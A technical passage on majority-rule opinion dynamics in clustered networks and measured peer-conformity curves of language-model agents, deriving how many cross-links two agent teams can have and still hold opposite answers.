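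1/(1 − c) = 3y − 2y².

The right-hand side has a maximum of 9/8, at y = 3/4, so the equation has a solution only if c is at most 1/9, or 11.1%. At that limit, 84% of the team still holds the team's answer. For 2-Choices, the corresponding calculation gives a quadratic equation that has solutions only if c is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%.

These limits are a little lower than the 12.5% and 19.1% for two equal teams because a fixed majority has no dissenters. In a balanced split, the opposing team has some dissenters, who add support to the other side.

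Cruciani, Mimun and colleagues (2020), in *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models*, prove the 3-Majority limit in a setting where an adversary makes each sampled neighbour appear to hold the opposing answer with probability p, whatever its real answer. Sampling a fixed outsider with probability c has the same effect. If everyone starts with the original answer, the critical value of p is 1/9 for samples of three and rises towards 1/2 as samples grow. By the same equation, it is about 17% for samples of five and 20% for seven. Below the critical value, the original majority survives for more rounds than any polynomial in the size of the network, while above it the majority disappears within a number of rounds that doesn't depend on that size.

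They find the same critical values if the adversary instead makes agents adopt the opposing answer outright with probability p. Full majority has a critical value of 1/2, and the voter rule has none, since any constant p quickly overturns the majority. At the two teams' cross-link share of 9.1%, a team using the voter rule and facing a fixed opposing majority would be expected to lose its majority after eight rounds.

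The 2-Choices limit comes from *Phase Transition of the 2-Choices Dynamics on Core-Periphery Networks* (Cruciani, Natale and colleagues, 2018), which studies how a densely linked core can impose its answer on the rest of a network. The limit depends on agents keeping their current answer when their two samples disagree, which allows a cluster to hold out. If they tossed a coin instead, they would answer yes with probability x² + x(1 − x) = x, which is the voter rule, and there would be no threshold.

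Both proofs require every agent's number of neighbours to grow faster than log n, but neither requires the network to come from the stochastic block model. A later version of *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models* uses this to show when two clusters with opposite majorities stay split. The split survives if each cluster would keep its majority even in the worst case, where every agent in the other cluster always holds the opposite opinion. The same reasoning should apply to any number of clusters of any sizes, as long as no agent has more than the critical share of its links outside its own cluster.

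The size of a team's starting majority also matters. At a cross-link share of 9.1%, a 3-Majority team needs more than about 70% of its members (35 of 50) to hold its opinion at the start. The number holding it then settles at about 47. With a smaller starting majority, the team is expected to lose.

A split between small teams can survive only a few outside links. In a fully linked team of ten, each agent has nine links to teammates. If each also has one outside link, the cross-link share is 10%, which is below the limits for both rules. A second outside link each raises the share to 18%, which is above both limits. With only ten agents, chance could end the split early even at one outside link each.

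### Adding random answers

The analysis so far assumes that agents in a unanimous population never change their answers. Language models are less consistent, so it matters how much randomness a split can survive.

Lambiotte and Ausloos, in *Coexistence of opposite opinions in a network with communities*, study two equal clusters with the same cross-link ratio r. At each step they pick an agent at random. With probability w, it chooses its answer by a coin toss. Otherwise it forms a group with two of its neighbours, and all three adopt the majority answer among them. They find three regimes:

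- If w is above 3/5, the population is disordered. Both clusters hover around 50% yes, whatever the value of r.
- If w is below 3/5, both clusters can settle on the same answer, again for any r.
- If w is below 3/5 and r is also below −1 + 2√(3(1 − w)/(9 − 7w)), the clusters can settle on opposite answers. Whether they do depends on where they start.

Without coin tosses, opposite answers can survive up to r ≈ 0.155, which is between the thresholds for 3-Majority and 2-Choices. The chosen agent's own answer counts in the vote, which helps to preserve a split, as it does under 2-Choices. But all three agents adopt the result, so two agents from one cluster can also convert an agent from another, which weakens the split. The threshold falls to 0.124 when 20% of steps are coin tosses (w = 0.2) and reaches zero at 60% (w = 3/5). At r = 0.1, opposite answers can survive until about 31% of steps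 are coin tosses.

The change from opposite answers to the same answer is discontinuous. With no coin tosses, each cluster still has about 85% agreement just below the threshold, and just above it one cluster switches completely to the other's answer. Lambiotte and Ausloos confirmed the predictions in simulations with 10,000 agents. They note that, near the boundary, a few more links or slightly more randomness could flip a whole community. They also note that clusters whose r is above the threshold can't be detected from the answers of majority-following agents, so a population without a split may still have a clustered network.

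Adding coin tosses to ordinary 3-Majority simply multiplies g by 1 − w. The steps of the original derivation then give

r* = (1 − 3w)/(7 − 3w).

This equals 1/7 at w = 0 and falls to zero at w = 1/3. At r = 0.1, the teams can hold opposite answers only while fewer than 11% of answers are coin tosses. This limit is much lower than the one in Lambiotte and Ausloos's model, but most of the gap arises because theirs is a share of steps rather than answers. Each vote in their model sets three agents' answers, while each coin toss sets one. When 60% of steps in their model are coin tosses, only a third of adopted answers are random, which matches the limit for 3-Majority.

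The full-majority rule tolerates far more noise, because an agent that reads all its neighbours averages out most of their random answers. In the majority-vote model, an agent adopts its neighbours' majority answer with probability 1 − f and the minority answer with probability f. *A Majority-Vote Model On Multiplex Networks with Community Structure* (Peng and Porter, 2022) describes earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found two transitions on clustered networks as f falls. The population first moves gradually from disorder to a shared preference. At a lower f, under certain conditions, states in which the clusters favour different answers appear abruptly.

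Peng and Porter extend the model to agents with two kinds of relationship, each with its own clusters. Opposite answers can persist under a wider range of conditions when the two sets of clusters overlap more closely. If we apply their approximation to a single kind of relationship, with 22 links per agent and r = 0.1, opposite answers survive up to f ≈ 0.32. This is equivalent to agents choosing by coin toss 64% of the time, since half of the tosses land on the majority answer anyway.

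At such noise levels, though, the teams only lean in opposite directions. Under full majority, just 60% of each team would agree at the limit. If a split requires 45 out of 50 agents in each team to agree, it can survive as long as coin tosses decide no more than about 5% of answers under 3-Majority, 9% under 2-Choices and 20% under full majority.

Clusters can also overlap by sharing members. *Majority Model on a network with communities* (Lambiotte, Ausloos and Hołyst) joins two fully linked clusters through agents that belong to both. Groups of three adopt their majority answer, and no agent picks its answer by coin toss. Opposite answers are stable as long as shared agents make up less than about 35.5% of each cluster, or at most 17 members in a cluster of 50. The split survives this much overlap because shared agents hear both sides equally, so they divide evenly between the two answers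 and put little net pressure on either cluster. In simulations with a million agents per cluster, the split disappeared at about 32%, because near the threshold even populations of this size left the split state within 100 steps per agent.

### The limits for the two teams of 50

The table applies these results to agents with 20 links to teammates. The last two columns use the example's actual ratio of r = 0.1, or two cross-links per agent. All the figures come from formulas for averages, and the full-majority row assumes that every agent has the same number of links.

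| Rule | Cross-link share at which a split fails | The same limit in cross-links per agent | Cross-links per agent a team can have against a fixed opposing majority | Agents who agree with their team at r = 0.1 | Coin-toss answers at which opposite majorities disappear at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | No threshold | None | None | No lasting split | No lasting split |
| 3-Majority | 12.5% | 2.9 | 2.5 | 48 of 50 | 11% |
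| 2-Choices | 19.1% | 4.7 | 4.1 | 49 of 50 | 20% |
| Full majority | 50% | 20 | 20 | 50 of 50 | About 64% |

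## How a split forms and how long it lasts

A split can survive when the cross-link ratio is below the threshold, but two clusters must first come to hold opposite answers. Cruciani and colleagues proved that this can happen by chance when 2-Choices agents choose their starting answers by coin flip on a network with two clusters of n agents and very few links between them. The probability that the population splits within order log n rounds doesn't shrink to zero as the clusters grow. Once split, the population almost certainly stays split for n^c rounds, for any constant c, provided n is large enough.

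The theorem has three conditions:

- The network is regular. Every agent has exactly a links inside its cluster and b outside, making d = a + b in total.
- The cross-link share b/d is at most of order 1/√n.
- Each cluster is well connected internally. Imagine a walker who follows random links within a cluster. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how slowly the walker's position stops depending on where it started, and λ must be at most of order n^(−1/4). This forces every agent to have at least order √n links inside its cluster.

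For clusters of 10,000, these conditions allow something like 99 links inside the cluster and one outside per agent.

### From coin flips to opposite majorities

When each agent's starting answer is a coin flip, one answer typically leads by about √n agents in a cluster of n. In a cluster of 10,000, that is a lead of about 100, for example 5,050 to 4,950. The two clusters' leads are independent, so they favour opposite answers half the time. The proof applies only when the clusters favour opposite answers and both leads are at least a certain multiple of √n. If that multiple were 1, about 5% of starts would meet both conditions.

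Under 2-Choices, a small lead in a single cluster then grows by about half per round on average. Cruciani and colleagues prove only that a lead of s agents grows by at least a sixteenth in a round with probability at least 1 − exp(−2s²/(1024n)). This much weaker bound is enough because each successful round makes the next more likely to succeed, and the chance of failure shrinks so quickly that, with constant probability, no round fails. Both leads then reach √n log n, or about 920 agents in a cluster of 10,000, within order log log n rounds. Random fluctuations are still only of order √n per round, so they almost never reverse a lead of this size.

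From there, the number of dissenters in each cluster falls to about log n in order log n more rounds. If every round changes the cluster by the average amount, a cluster of 10,000 agents goes from a lead of 100 to near-unanimity in about 15 rounds.

Dissenters keep appearing even in a unanimous cluster. An agent there switches only if both its draws are outsiders, which has probability (b/d)², or at most about 1/n. With n agents in the cluster, we expect about one new dissenter per round, whatever the cluster's size, while nearly all existing dissenters switch back. The number of dissenters therefore behaves roughly like a Poisson variable with a constant mean, and the chance that it exceeds a large multiple of log n / log log n in any one round is smaller than any chosen power of 1/n. This is why the split lasts for n^c rounds. The bound on dissenters is tight, because a long enough run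 will include rounds with about that many.

The theorem's guarantee of a "constant" probability is weak. For a lead of exactly √n, the formula guarantees only a 0.2% chance that the lead grows. The true chance of a split is probably not far below a half when cross-links are this sparse. It can't be close to 1, because the two leads are as likely to favour the same answer as different ones, and if they favour the same answer, the population soon becomes nearly unanimous. Cruciani and colleagues therefore run the process many times to reveal the clusters reliably.

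They also suggest an application to biology. An interbreeding population with two loosely connected groups could divide into two species if a mutation spreads more than proportionally to how common it is among an individual's neighbours.

### Why a fixed share of cross-links makes a split less likely

If the two teams of 50 grew while r remained 0.1, their cross-link share would stay at 1/11 and the theorem wouldn't apply. Its growth step works only for leads of at least

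4(2√2·b/d + λ²) × n.

At b/d = 1/11 this is more than n, so no lead is large enough, whatever the size of the teams. Cruciani and colleagues acknowledge that denser cross-links would need a different approach. They expect that more work could relax the requirement for a regular network.

Shimizu and Shiraga do allow r to stay constant, but their exponentially long-lived split starts from a configuration chosen to produce it. Neither theorem gives the probability that starting opinions set by coin flips lead to a split at r = 0.1.

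Later work closes part of this gap. In their paper on k-majority, Cruciani and colleagues also let each agent start with a given answer with probability q, independently of the others. Suppose each agent in team A starts with yes with probability q, and each agent in team B starts with no with the same probability. At a cross-link share of 1/11, their results imply that large 3-Majority teams settle into a split within a constant number of rounds if q is above about 70%, the same starting majority that a team needs against a fixed opposing team. At q = 60%, the same argument works only if the cross-link share is below about 5.5%. The argument doesn't cover coin-flip starts (q = 50%) at any constant cross-link share, and for these the paper refers back to the "lucky" starts of the earlier theorem.

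Research on related rules hasn't filled the gap either. *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs* analyses what happens under the full-majority rule when one opinion starts with a lead of order √N, the size that coin flips would typically produce, but it uses a single random network of N agents without clusters. *Consensus in label propagation on binomial random graphs* (2023) studies label propagation, a relative of full majority that programmers use to find clusters. It mentions only two earlier rigorous analyses on random networks, and no direct way to extend results from a single random network to the stochastic block model. One of those two analyses, by Kothapalli, Pemmaraju and Sardeshmukh, covers the block model. It allows more cross-links than the 2-Choices theorem but requires much denser clusters.

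The remaining obstacle is probably more than technical, because near an even start, a lead that both teams share grows faster than leads in opposite directions. Under 3-Majority, a small shared lead grows by a factor of 1.5 per round. Opposite leads partly cancel each other, so the factor falls to 1.5 × (1 − r)/(1 + r), which is 1.23 at r = 0.1. Lambiotte and Ausloos find the same pattern in their model. At r = 0.1, their formulas give growth rates of 0.75 for a shared lead and 0.40 for opposite leads.

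A random start contains some of each. Suppose team A begins with 31 yes answers out of 50 and team B with 20. Yes leads by 12 in A and no leads by 10 in B, so 51 of the 100 agents start with yes. If we follow the averages at r = 0.1, this start ends in a split. If team B instead begins with 21 yes answers, the shared lead grows quickly enough to turn everyone to yes. For a split to form, the teams must therefore start with opposite majorities that are almost equally strong.

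Larger teams are less likely to split because their relative leads start out smaller, which gives the shared part more rounds to overtake the opposite part. Combining these growth rates with the usual random fluctuations suggests that, at r = 0.1, the chance of a split falls roughly like n^(−0.5) under 3-Majority and n^(−0.23) under 2-Choices. Making both teams a hundred times larger would cut the chance to about a tenth of its value under 3-Majority and a third under 2-Choices. For two 3-Majority teams of 50 that start with coin flips, the chance is roughly one in ten. If this reasoning is right, the theorem's constant probability can't extend to a constant r. It holds when r is of order 1/√n because the two growth rates are then so close that the shared part gains little on the opposite part in order log n rounds.

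*Divergence and Consensus in Majority Rule* (2021) shows two simulation runs with N = 80 in which agents heed members of the other class 3% of the time. Both runs begin at exactly 50% yes in each class. One quickly reaches consensus, while the other stays near a split for a long time before it does. Under the majority rule in that study, a split is possible only if agents heed the other class less than about 11% of the time.

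### When agents start with evidence

Agents usually have some reason for their first answer. Suppose the client did mean a particular Friday, and let M be the probability that most of a cluster starts with the right answer. If the two clusters are the same size and their errors are independent, they start with opposite majorities with probability

2M(1 − M).

If each agent is independently right with probability 0.6, the probability M that a cluster's majority is right is 0.846 for a cluster of 25 and 0.979 for a cluster of 101. The chance that two clusters of equal size have opposite majorities is about 26% for clusters of 25, 14% for clusters of 51 and 4% for clusters of 101. If individual accuracy is 0.5, both M and the chance of opposite majorities are one half for clusters of any odd size. Modest individual accuracy makes opposite majorities rare in large clusters, as long as the agents'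 errors are independent.

Members of a team often rely on the same material, though, such as one set of notes from a client call. Suppose each team has its own notes, which are helpful half the time and misleading the other half. Agents are right with probability 0.8 if their notes are helpful and 0.4 if they are misleading. Individual accuracy is still 0.6 overall, but a large team will now nearly always be right when its notes are helpful and wrong when they are misleading. The table compares this with independent errors and with both teams reading the same notes.

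| Agents per cluster | Independent errors | Each cluster has its own notes | Both clusters share the same notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 47% | 27% |
| 25 | 26% | 49% | 13% |
| 101 | 4% | 50% | 2% |

When each cluster has its own notes, making the clusters larger no longer makes opposite majorities less likely. At 101 agents, the chance of opposite majorities rises from 4% to 50%, because one cluster often has helpful notes while the other has misleading ones. When all agents share the same notes, misleading notes push both clusters in the same direction, so they are more likely to agree, even if on the wrong answer. A preference in the model that all the agents run on would have a similar effect.

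The chance of opposite starting majorities can exceed a half if the clusters' evidence differs systematically. If team A's instructions define "next Friday" as the Friday of this week and team B's define it as the one after, the teams will almost always start with opposite majorities. Those majorities would also be strong, which a split at r = 0.1 needs. When opposite majorities arise only from an individual accuracy of 0.6, they are typically too unequal for the split to last. For example, if 16 of 25 agents are right in one cluster and 11 of 25 in the other, the averages under 3-Majority lead both clusters to the right answer. Unless cross-links are very sparse, the table's percentages are therefore better read as upper estimates of how often a lasting split follows.

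### How a split ends

Under 2-Choices and 3-Majority, a split ends when enough agents in one team happen to draw the other team's answer. At r = 0.1, a 3-Majority team of 50 has to go from its usual two dissenters to more than 15. The probability of this happening in a single round is only a few in ten billion. A series of smaller increases is far more likely, because once a team has several dissenters, their number tends to fall slowly. On average, five dissenters become 4.2 in the next round, ten become 8.9, and 15 become 14.7. Several rounds with slightly more defections than average can therefore take the team past 15. The other team's answer then takes over, usually within some tens of rounds.

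Physicists call the arrangement at this point a critical configuration. In the Ising model, a physics model, neighbouring units tend to line up but sometimes flip at random. *Ising model on clustered networks* (2022) describes critical configurations for two communities in this model and the time it takes to reach them. It leaves escapes among three or more communities as an open problem, because the new opinion can spread between them in several ways.

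The lifetime of a split grows exponentially with team size n, but the growth rate can be low. For 3-Majority at r = 0.1, a rough calculation from the probabilities of these unlucky runs gives a lifetime proportional to about exp(0.06n). Two teams of 50 would then stay split for around 500 rounds on average, which is longer than most jobs last, and two teams of 100 for about 10,000 rounds.

The distance from the threshold matters just as much. If each agent has one cross-link instead of two, so that r = 0.05, the same calculation gives teams of 50 a lifetime of more than a million rounds. The lifetime is longer because an agent is much less likely to draw outsiders and because a team can recover from about 20 dissenters instead of 15.

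### Teams of five or ten

Teams of software agents often have only a handful of members, and the theorems guarantee almost nothing for teams that small. A result that holds "for large enough n" may not apply to n = 5. Even an exponential bound is of little use, since exp(0.06n) is only 1.3 at n = 5 and 1.8 at n = 10.

For teams this small, we can directly calculate a split's average lifetime, which is the number of rounds before one team no longer has a majority for its original answer. Suppose two teams of five start unanimous, with opposite answers, and follow 3-Majority in synchronous rounds at r = 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each draw comes from the agent's own team with probability 10/11 and from the other team with probability 1/11, and that an agent can draw its own last answer.

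1. At the start, an agent sees its own team's answer in 10/11 of its draws. It keeps that answer with probability 3(10/11)² − 2(10/11)³ = 0.977.
2. The chance that all ten agents keep their answers is 0.977¹⁰, or 79%. So in about one round in five, at least one agent defects.
3. If one team drops to four loyal members while the other stays unanimous, each of its agents chooses the team's original answer with probability only 0.817 in the next round. The team has a 37% chance of returning to full agreement at once and a 4.5% chance of losing its majority at once.
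4. While the split lasts, each team has three, four or five loyal members. Because the teams are interchangeable, this leaves six different situations. The expected remaining time in each is one round plus the average of the expected times in the situations that can follow, with zero if either team has lost its majority.

Solving these six equations gives about 22 rounds from the unanimous start. A similar, slightly simplified calculation for 2-Choices gives about 80. The table shows how the 3-Majority figure changes with team size.

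| Agents per team | Average rounds until a team loses its majority (3-Majority, r = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22 |
| 10 | About 35 |
| 50 | About 500 |
| 100 | About 10,000 |

The figure for ten comes from treating the two teams as nearly independent. For five, this approximation changes the result by only about 3%. The last two figures come from the rougher calculation and could easily be off by half.

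Doubling the team size from five to ten agents adds only about 13 rounds to a split's lifetime, but doubling it from 50 to 100 multiplies the lifetime by about 20. In small teams, the lifetime is mostly the time needed for a few ordinary defections, and its exponential growth with team size becomes visible only in larger teams. An experimenter who tested only teams of five and ten might reasonably conclude that splits are short-lived at any size.

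In an example from Lambiotte and colleagues, two fully linked clusters of 20 share four members and start with opposite answers. They remain split for a while, until random fluctuations lead the whole population to one answer. The time this takes grows without limit as the clusters get larger.

A temporary split can still outlast a short task. Two teams of five that start with opposite answers have roughly a 70% chance of remaining split after eight rounds, the length of El and colleagues' runs. After 20 rounds the chance is about 40%.

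Small teams can also appear split by chance. If two teams of five agents answer by coin flip, there is a 7% chance that at least four members of one team say yes and at least four of the other say no, before any agent has seen a neighbour's answer. For two teams of 50, the chance that at least 80% of one team say yes and at least 80% of the other say no is less than one in a billion.

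## How language models respond to their neighbours' answers

Researchers have measured response curves for about twenty language models. A model's curve lets us calculate how many cross-links a split among agents running that model could survive. When the options are arbitrary, the more capable models follow the majority at least as strongly as a 3-Majority agent does. When the question has real content, the response also depends on that content, the agent's previous answer and the number of neighbours it sees.

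### Measuring the majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, put N copies of a model in a group where every agent sees every other. Half the agents start with one opinion and half with another. The program then picks one agent at a time, shows it the others' current opinions, listed under random names, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The prompt doesn't favour either opinion or instruct the agent to conform. The agent has no memory, and the list leaves out its own opinion, so its last answer can't influence its next one.

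The two opinions are the letters k and z, because the models preferred "yes" to "no" too strongly for a clean measurement. The program also swaps the letters at random to cancel any remaining preference. The results therefore describe how models respond to their peers when they have no other reason to choose.

With an average opinion of m among the other agents, the probability that an agent picked the first option was close to

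P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as β grows the curve approaches the full-majority rule. For an agent with 12 yes neighbours out of 20, m is 0.2. It answers yes with probability 65% if β = 1.5, which is almost exactly the 3-Majority figure, and with probability 77% if β = 3.

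When its neighbours are unanimous, a 3-Majority agent always agrees with them, but an agent that follows the curve gives the other answer about 5% of the time at β = 1.5 and about 0.2% of the time at β = 3. The population can therefore leave any state, including full agreement.

This formula fitted nine of the ten models. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

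In a group where everyone sees everyone, a small lead m becomes about βm after each agent has updated once. If β is below 1, the lead fades and the group stays disordered. If β is above 1, the lead grows until it reaches a solution of m = tanh(βm). Some agents still dissent at that point (about N·e^(−2β) when β is large), so a group becomes unanimous quickly only if β is above roughly ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents.

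De Marzo and colleagues ran 20 simulations with 50 agents for each of five models, with ten updates per agent on average. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity every time, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but did not reach unanimity within those updates.

For most models, β falls as the group grows. The critical group size is the number of agents, N, at which β has dropped to ½ ln N. Larger groups take exponentially long to reach unanimity. The critical size is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, which implies β values of about 1.7, 2.2 and 3.5 at those sizes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above ½ ln N at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

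In one demonstration, 150 Llama 3 70B agents failed to agree, so the experimenters' program split them into groups by opinion and let each group try again. It kept splitting the groups until they were small enough to agree. The result resembles local consensus, but the program separated the agents, whereas the links in a clustered network exist beforehand.

The wording of the prompt can also change the curve. Two of five paraphrases gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that tanh didn't fit, and one had a similar but smaller effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 Turbo's curve was stable.

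### Newer models, and why the force weakens in large groups

All ten of these models date from 2023 or 2024. A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), covers nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy and social justice. The tanh curve again fitted nearly every combination of model and opinion pair, once the formula included a term for the model's own preference between the two opinions.

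Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, used the original prompt to measure β in six models, some of them much more recent:

- Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even weak majorities without error at every group size, so they behave like full-majority agents.
- DeepSeek's chat model had a β of about 1.9 at every group size.
- GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B had a β that fell as groups grew. Itkin puts their critical sizes at roughly 900, 1,600 and 1,600 agents.

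The critical size for GPT-4o is more than ten times the earlier estimate. Part of the gap comes from how the threshold is defined, because Itkin counts consensus as lost only when β falls to 1, rather than to ½ ln N. Itkin also notes that this way of measuring overestimates β in small groups. The finding that β falls in some models but not in others is more reliable than any of the estimated critical sizes.

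Itkin's experiments also suggest why β falls. All the models could follow a 75% majority however long the list was, and they missed only weak majorities in long lists. When Itkin added the totals for each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline disappeared. De Marzo and colleagues had argued that counting wasn't the problem, because models asked to find the most frequent letter in a list did about as well with 501 letters as with 51. Both results make sense if the models can count when asked to, but don't count carefully when asked which opinion to support.

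The two teams' prompts contain totals, such as 17 yes and 5 no. If Itkin's explanation is right, having more neighbours would weaken the majority force very little with these prompts. It could weaken the force much more if agents had to read a long series of individual messages and work out which answer was ahead.

### When the agent already has an answer

Agents that revise their work usually know what they said before. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how this affects their answers. They told a model that it had previously answered yes (or no) to a question about green energy, responsible AI or mandatory vaccination, and what percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite answer. They then asked for a final answer, repeating each combination 30 times.

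Again, the probability of switching followed an S-shaped curve, but its midpoint was often far from one half. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested on fewer questions, switched at about 40–50%, so a large minority was sometimes enough.

The kind of question also affected how much disagreement it took to change Gemini's answer. When the question was about a feeling towards the subject, Gemini changed a yes answer when 63% of peers disagreed, but changed a no only at 93%. When it was about valuing something, Gemini changed a yes at 85% and a no at 63%. Two clusters that held opposite answers would therefore not be equally easy to change.

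A high switching point makes an existing split between clusters more durable, but it can also stop one from forming. Suppose two clusters have each agreed on a different answer, and each agent switches only if more than 70% of its neighbours disagree with it. The split survives until more than 70% of each agent's links go to the other cluster, compared with 50% for agents that always copy the majority. In a cluster that starts at 60% yes, however, the agents answering no see only about 60% disagreement, so most of them keep their answer and the cluster stays divided. Local consensus among such agents therefore needs a strong starting majority in each cluster.

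Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, also found that agents drop an answer less readily than they adopt it. They told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that k of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then read off the probability that it would adopt the forecast too. The number of peers needed for a 50% chance varied widely:

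- Less plausible temperatures needed more peers.
- A plausible forecast needed three peers if the prompt described them as experts, but more than nine if it described them as unreliable.
- Agents with a sceptical persona never adopted the forecast, while agents with a credulous one needed a single peer.

They separately measured how likely agents were to keep a forecast they already believed. In simulated populations of 30, many permanent believers were needed to convince everyone, but the consensus then lasted even when none of them remained. The main results also held for Mistral 7B, another small model. It is unclear whether they hold for frontier models.

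### Questions with a right answer

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested whether models adopt a group's wrong answer even when they can work out the right one themselves. They used a version of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had done so. According to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the models answered three kinds of simple visual question correctly every time when alone, but began to give wrong answers after reading that a group of other participants had chosen them. The models conformed more often if the prompt called the others scientists or judges than if it called them children or chatbots.

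A single dissenting peer can change a model's answer if it gives a reason. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of open-weight models classify the same text independently. The tasks were answering yes-or-no commonsense questions, classifying sentiment as positive or negative, and detecting sarcasm. When the two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation, then answered again. An influence score measured how much the probability of the peer's answer rose, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. When each family was represented by its largest model, most pairs scored above 0.5, although some exchanges strengthened the model's original answer.

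Confidence when working alone did not protect a model from a peer's influence. On the sarcasm task, Gemma 27B alone gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95% of the texts, yet its average influence score when it faced a dissenting peer was 0.89. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was the least consistent model when alone, but its score was only 0.28. The outcome depended more on the model being influenced than on the dissenting peer.

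These scores measure how far a model moves, but not whether it moves towards the correct answer. El and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics problems and found that, in their communities, initially wrong majorities switched to the right answer more often than initially right majorities switched to a wrong one. They also fitted a tanh response of the same type, with separate strengths for different kinds of neighbour, and found that agents with the correct answer influenced others most.

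The two sets of findings lead to opposite predictions about whether a split over a fact will last. Correct answers have more influence than wrong ones, so they move both clusters toward the same answer and make a lasting split less likely. But if a model will abandon an easy correct answer when a whole group disagrees, a cluster that has settled on the wrong answer can keep it. A member that would have been right alone reads 20 wrong answers from its teammates and at most a few right ones from outside. It probably matters a great deal whether the outsiders explain their reasoning, because two who do may be harder to outvote than two who only add their votes to a tally.

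### The number of neighbours as well as the fraction

All four copying rules depend, at least on average, only on the fraction of neighbours who give an answer, so 2 yes answers out of 10 have the same effect as 20 out of 100. Baumann and Starnini tested whether this also holds for a language model by asking mistral:7b their post-sharing question about four political posts, with up to 155 contacts. They made 200 queries for every combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared the post, or about two million queries per post.

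When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the model almost never did, with a probability of 1% at most. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The fraction needed for an even chance of sharing fell steadily in larger networks of contacts:

| Contacts | Fraction sharing that gives a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% |
| 50 | 18–29% |
| 152 | 8–12% |

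The threshold is about 6 accounts for 20 contacts and 12 to 18 accounts for 152 contacts, so neither the number of accounts nor their percentage alone determines the model's response.

The content of the post mattered most when an agent had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the model shared a statement in favour of gun rights 82% of the time, but shared each of the three other posts at most 23% of the time. When agents had many contacts, sharing rates followed similar curves for all four posts.

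The curves for agents with many contacts also dipped sometimes, with one more sharing contact making the model slightly less likely to share. The dips were small compared with the overall rise in probability from near 0 to near 1, but a tanh curve can't reproduce them because it is monotonic.

These measurements come from one small model and one prompt, which told the agent to maximise engagement. That instruction may explain why the agents shared posts that most of their contacts had not. It doesn't match the goal of two teams trying to interpret a client's message. The method is more applicable to other settings than the numbers are, because it shows that a curve measured with one number of neighbours can be badly wrong for a different number.

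### Putting the measured curve into two clusters

None of these studies measured how many cross-links two clusters can have and still keep different majority answers, so the calculation below uses the tanh curve. It assumes two large clusters of equal size, made up of identical agents that have no memory and no preference between the answers. It also assumes that these agents respond to their neighbours as De Marzo and colleagues' agents responded to a whole group.

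The derivation is the same as for 3-Majority, except that an agent whose neighbours' average opinion is v now has an expected opinion of tanh(βv).

1. A balanced split, with team averages of s and −s, stays where it is if s = tanh(βus), where u is again (1 − r)/(1 + r). This has a positive solution only if βu is above 1.
2. Each round multiplies a small push of both teams towards the same answer by the slope of the curve at v = us, which is β(1 − s²).
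3. The push dies out if β(1 − s²) is below 1, which means that s must be larger than √(1 − 1/β).
4. Rearranging s = tanh(βus) gives u = artanh(s)/(βs), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This rises with s, so the smallest permitted s gives the smallest permitted u.

The split is therefore stable when

(1 − r)/(1 + r) > artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / √(β(β − 1)).

For β = 3, the right-hand side is 1.146/2.449 = 0.468, so the split is stable if r is below about 0.36, which corresponds to a cross-link share of 27%. For β = 1.5, the limit on r is about 0.14, a cross-link share of 12%. If β is below 1, neither cluster can reach a consensus of its own, so no split can form. The limits are the same whether agents update together or one at a time.

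The table applies the formula to agents that are each linked to 20 teammates. The models in the second column have roughly the β shown. For the models that De Marzo and colleagues measured, this is the β at the critical group size. The figures for the newer models come from Itkin.

| β | Model | Highest r for a stable split | Cross-link share | Cross-links per agent | Agents who agree with their team at r = 0.1 |
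|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | – | 0.06 | 6% | 1.2 | No lasting split |
| 1.5 | – | 0.14 | 12% | 2.7 | 42 of 50 |
| 1.7 | Llama 3 70B, group of 30 | 0.18 | 15% | 3.6 | 45 of 50 |
| 1.9 | DeepSeek chat | 0.22 | 18% | 4.3 | 47 of 50 |
| 2.2 | GPT-4o, group of 80 | 0.26 | 21% | 5.3 | 48 of 50 |
| 3 | – | 0.36 | 27% | 7.2 | 50 of 50 |
| 3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, group of 1,000 | 0.41 | 29% | 8.2 | 50 of 50 |
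| Very large | Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | Close to 1 | Close to 50% | Close to 20 | 50 of 50 |

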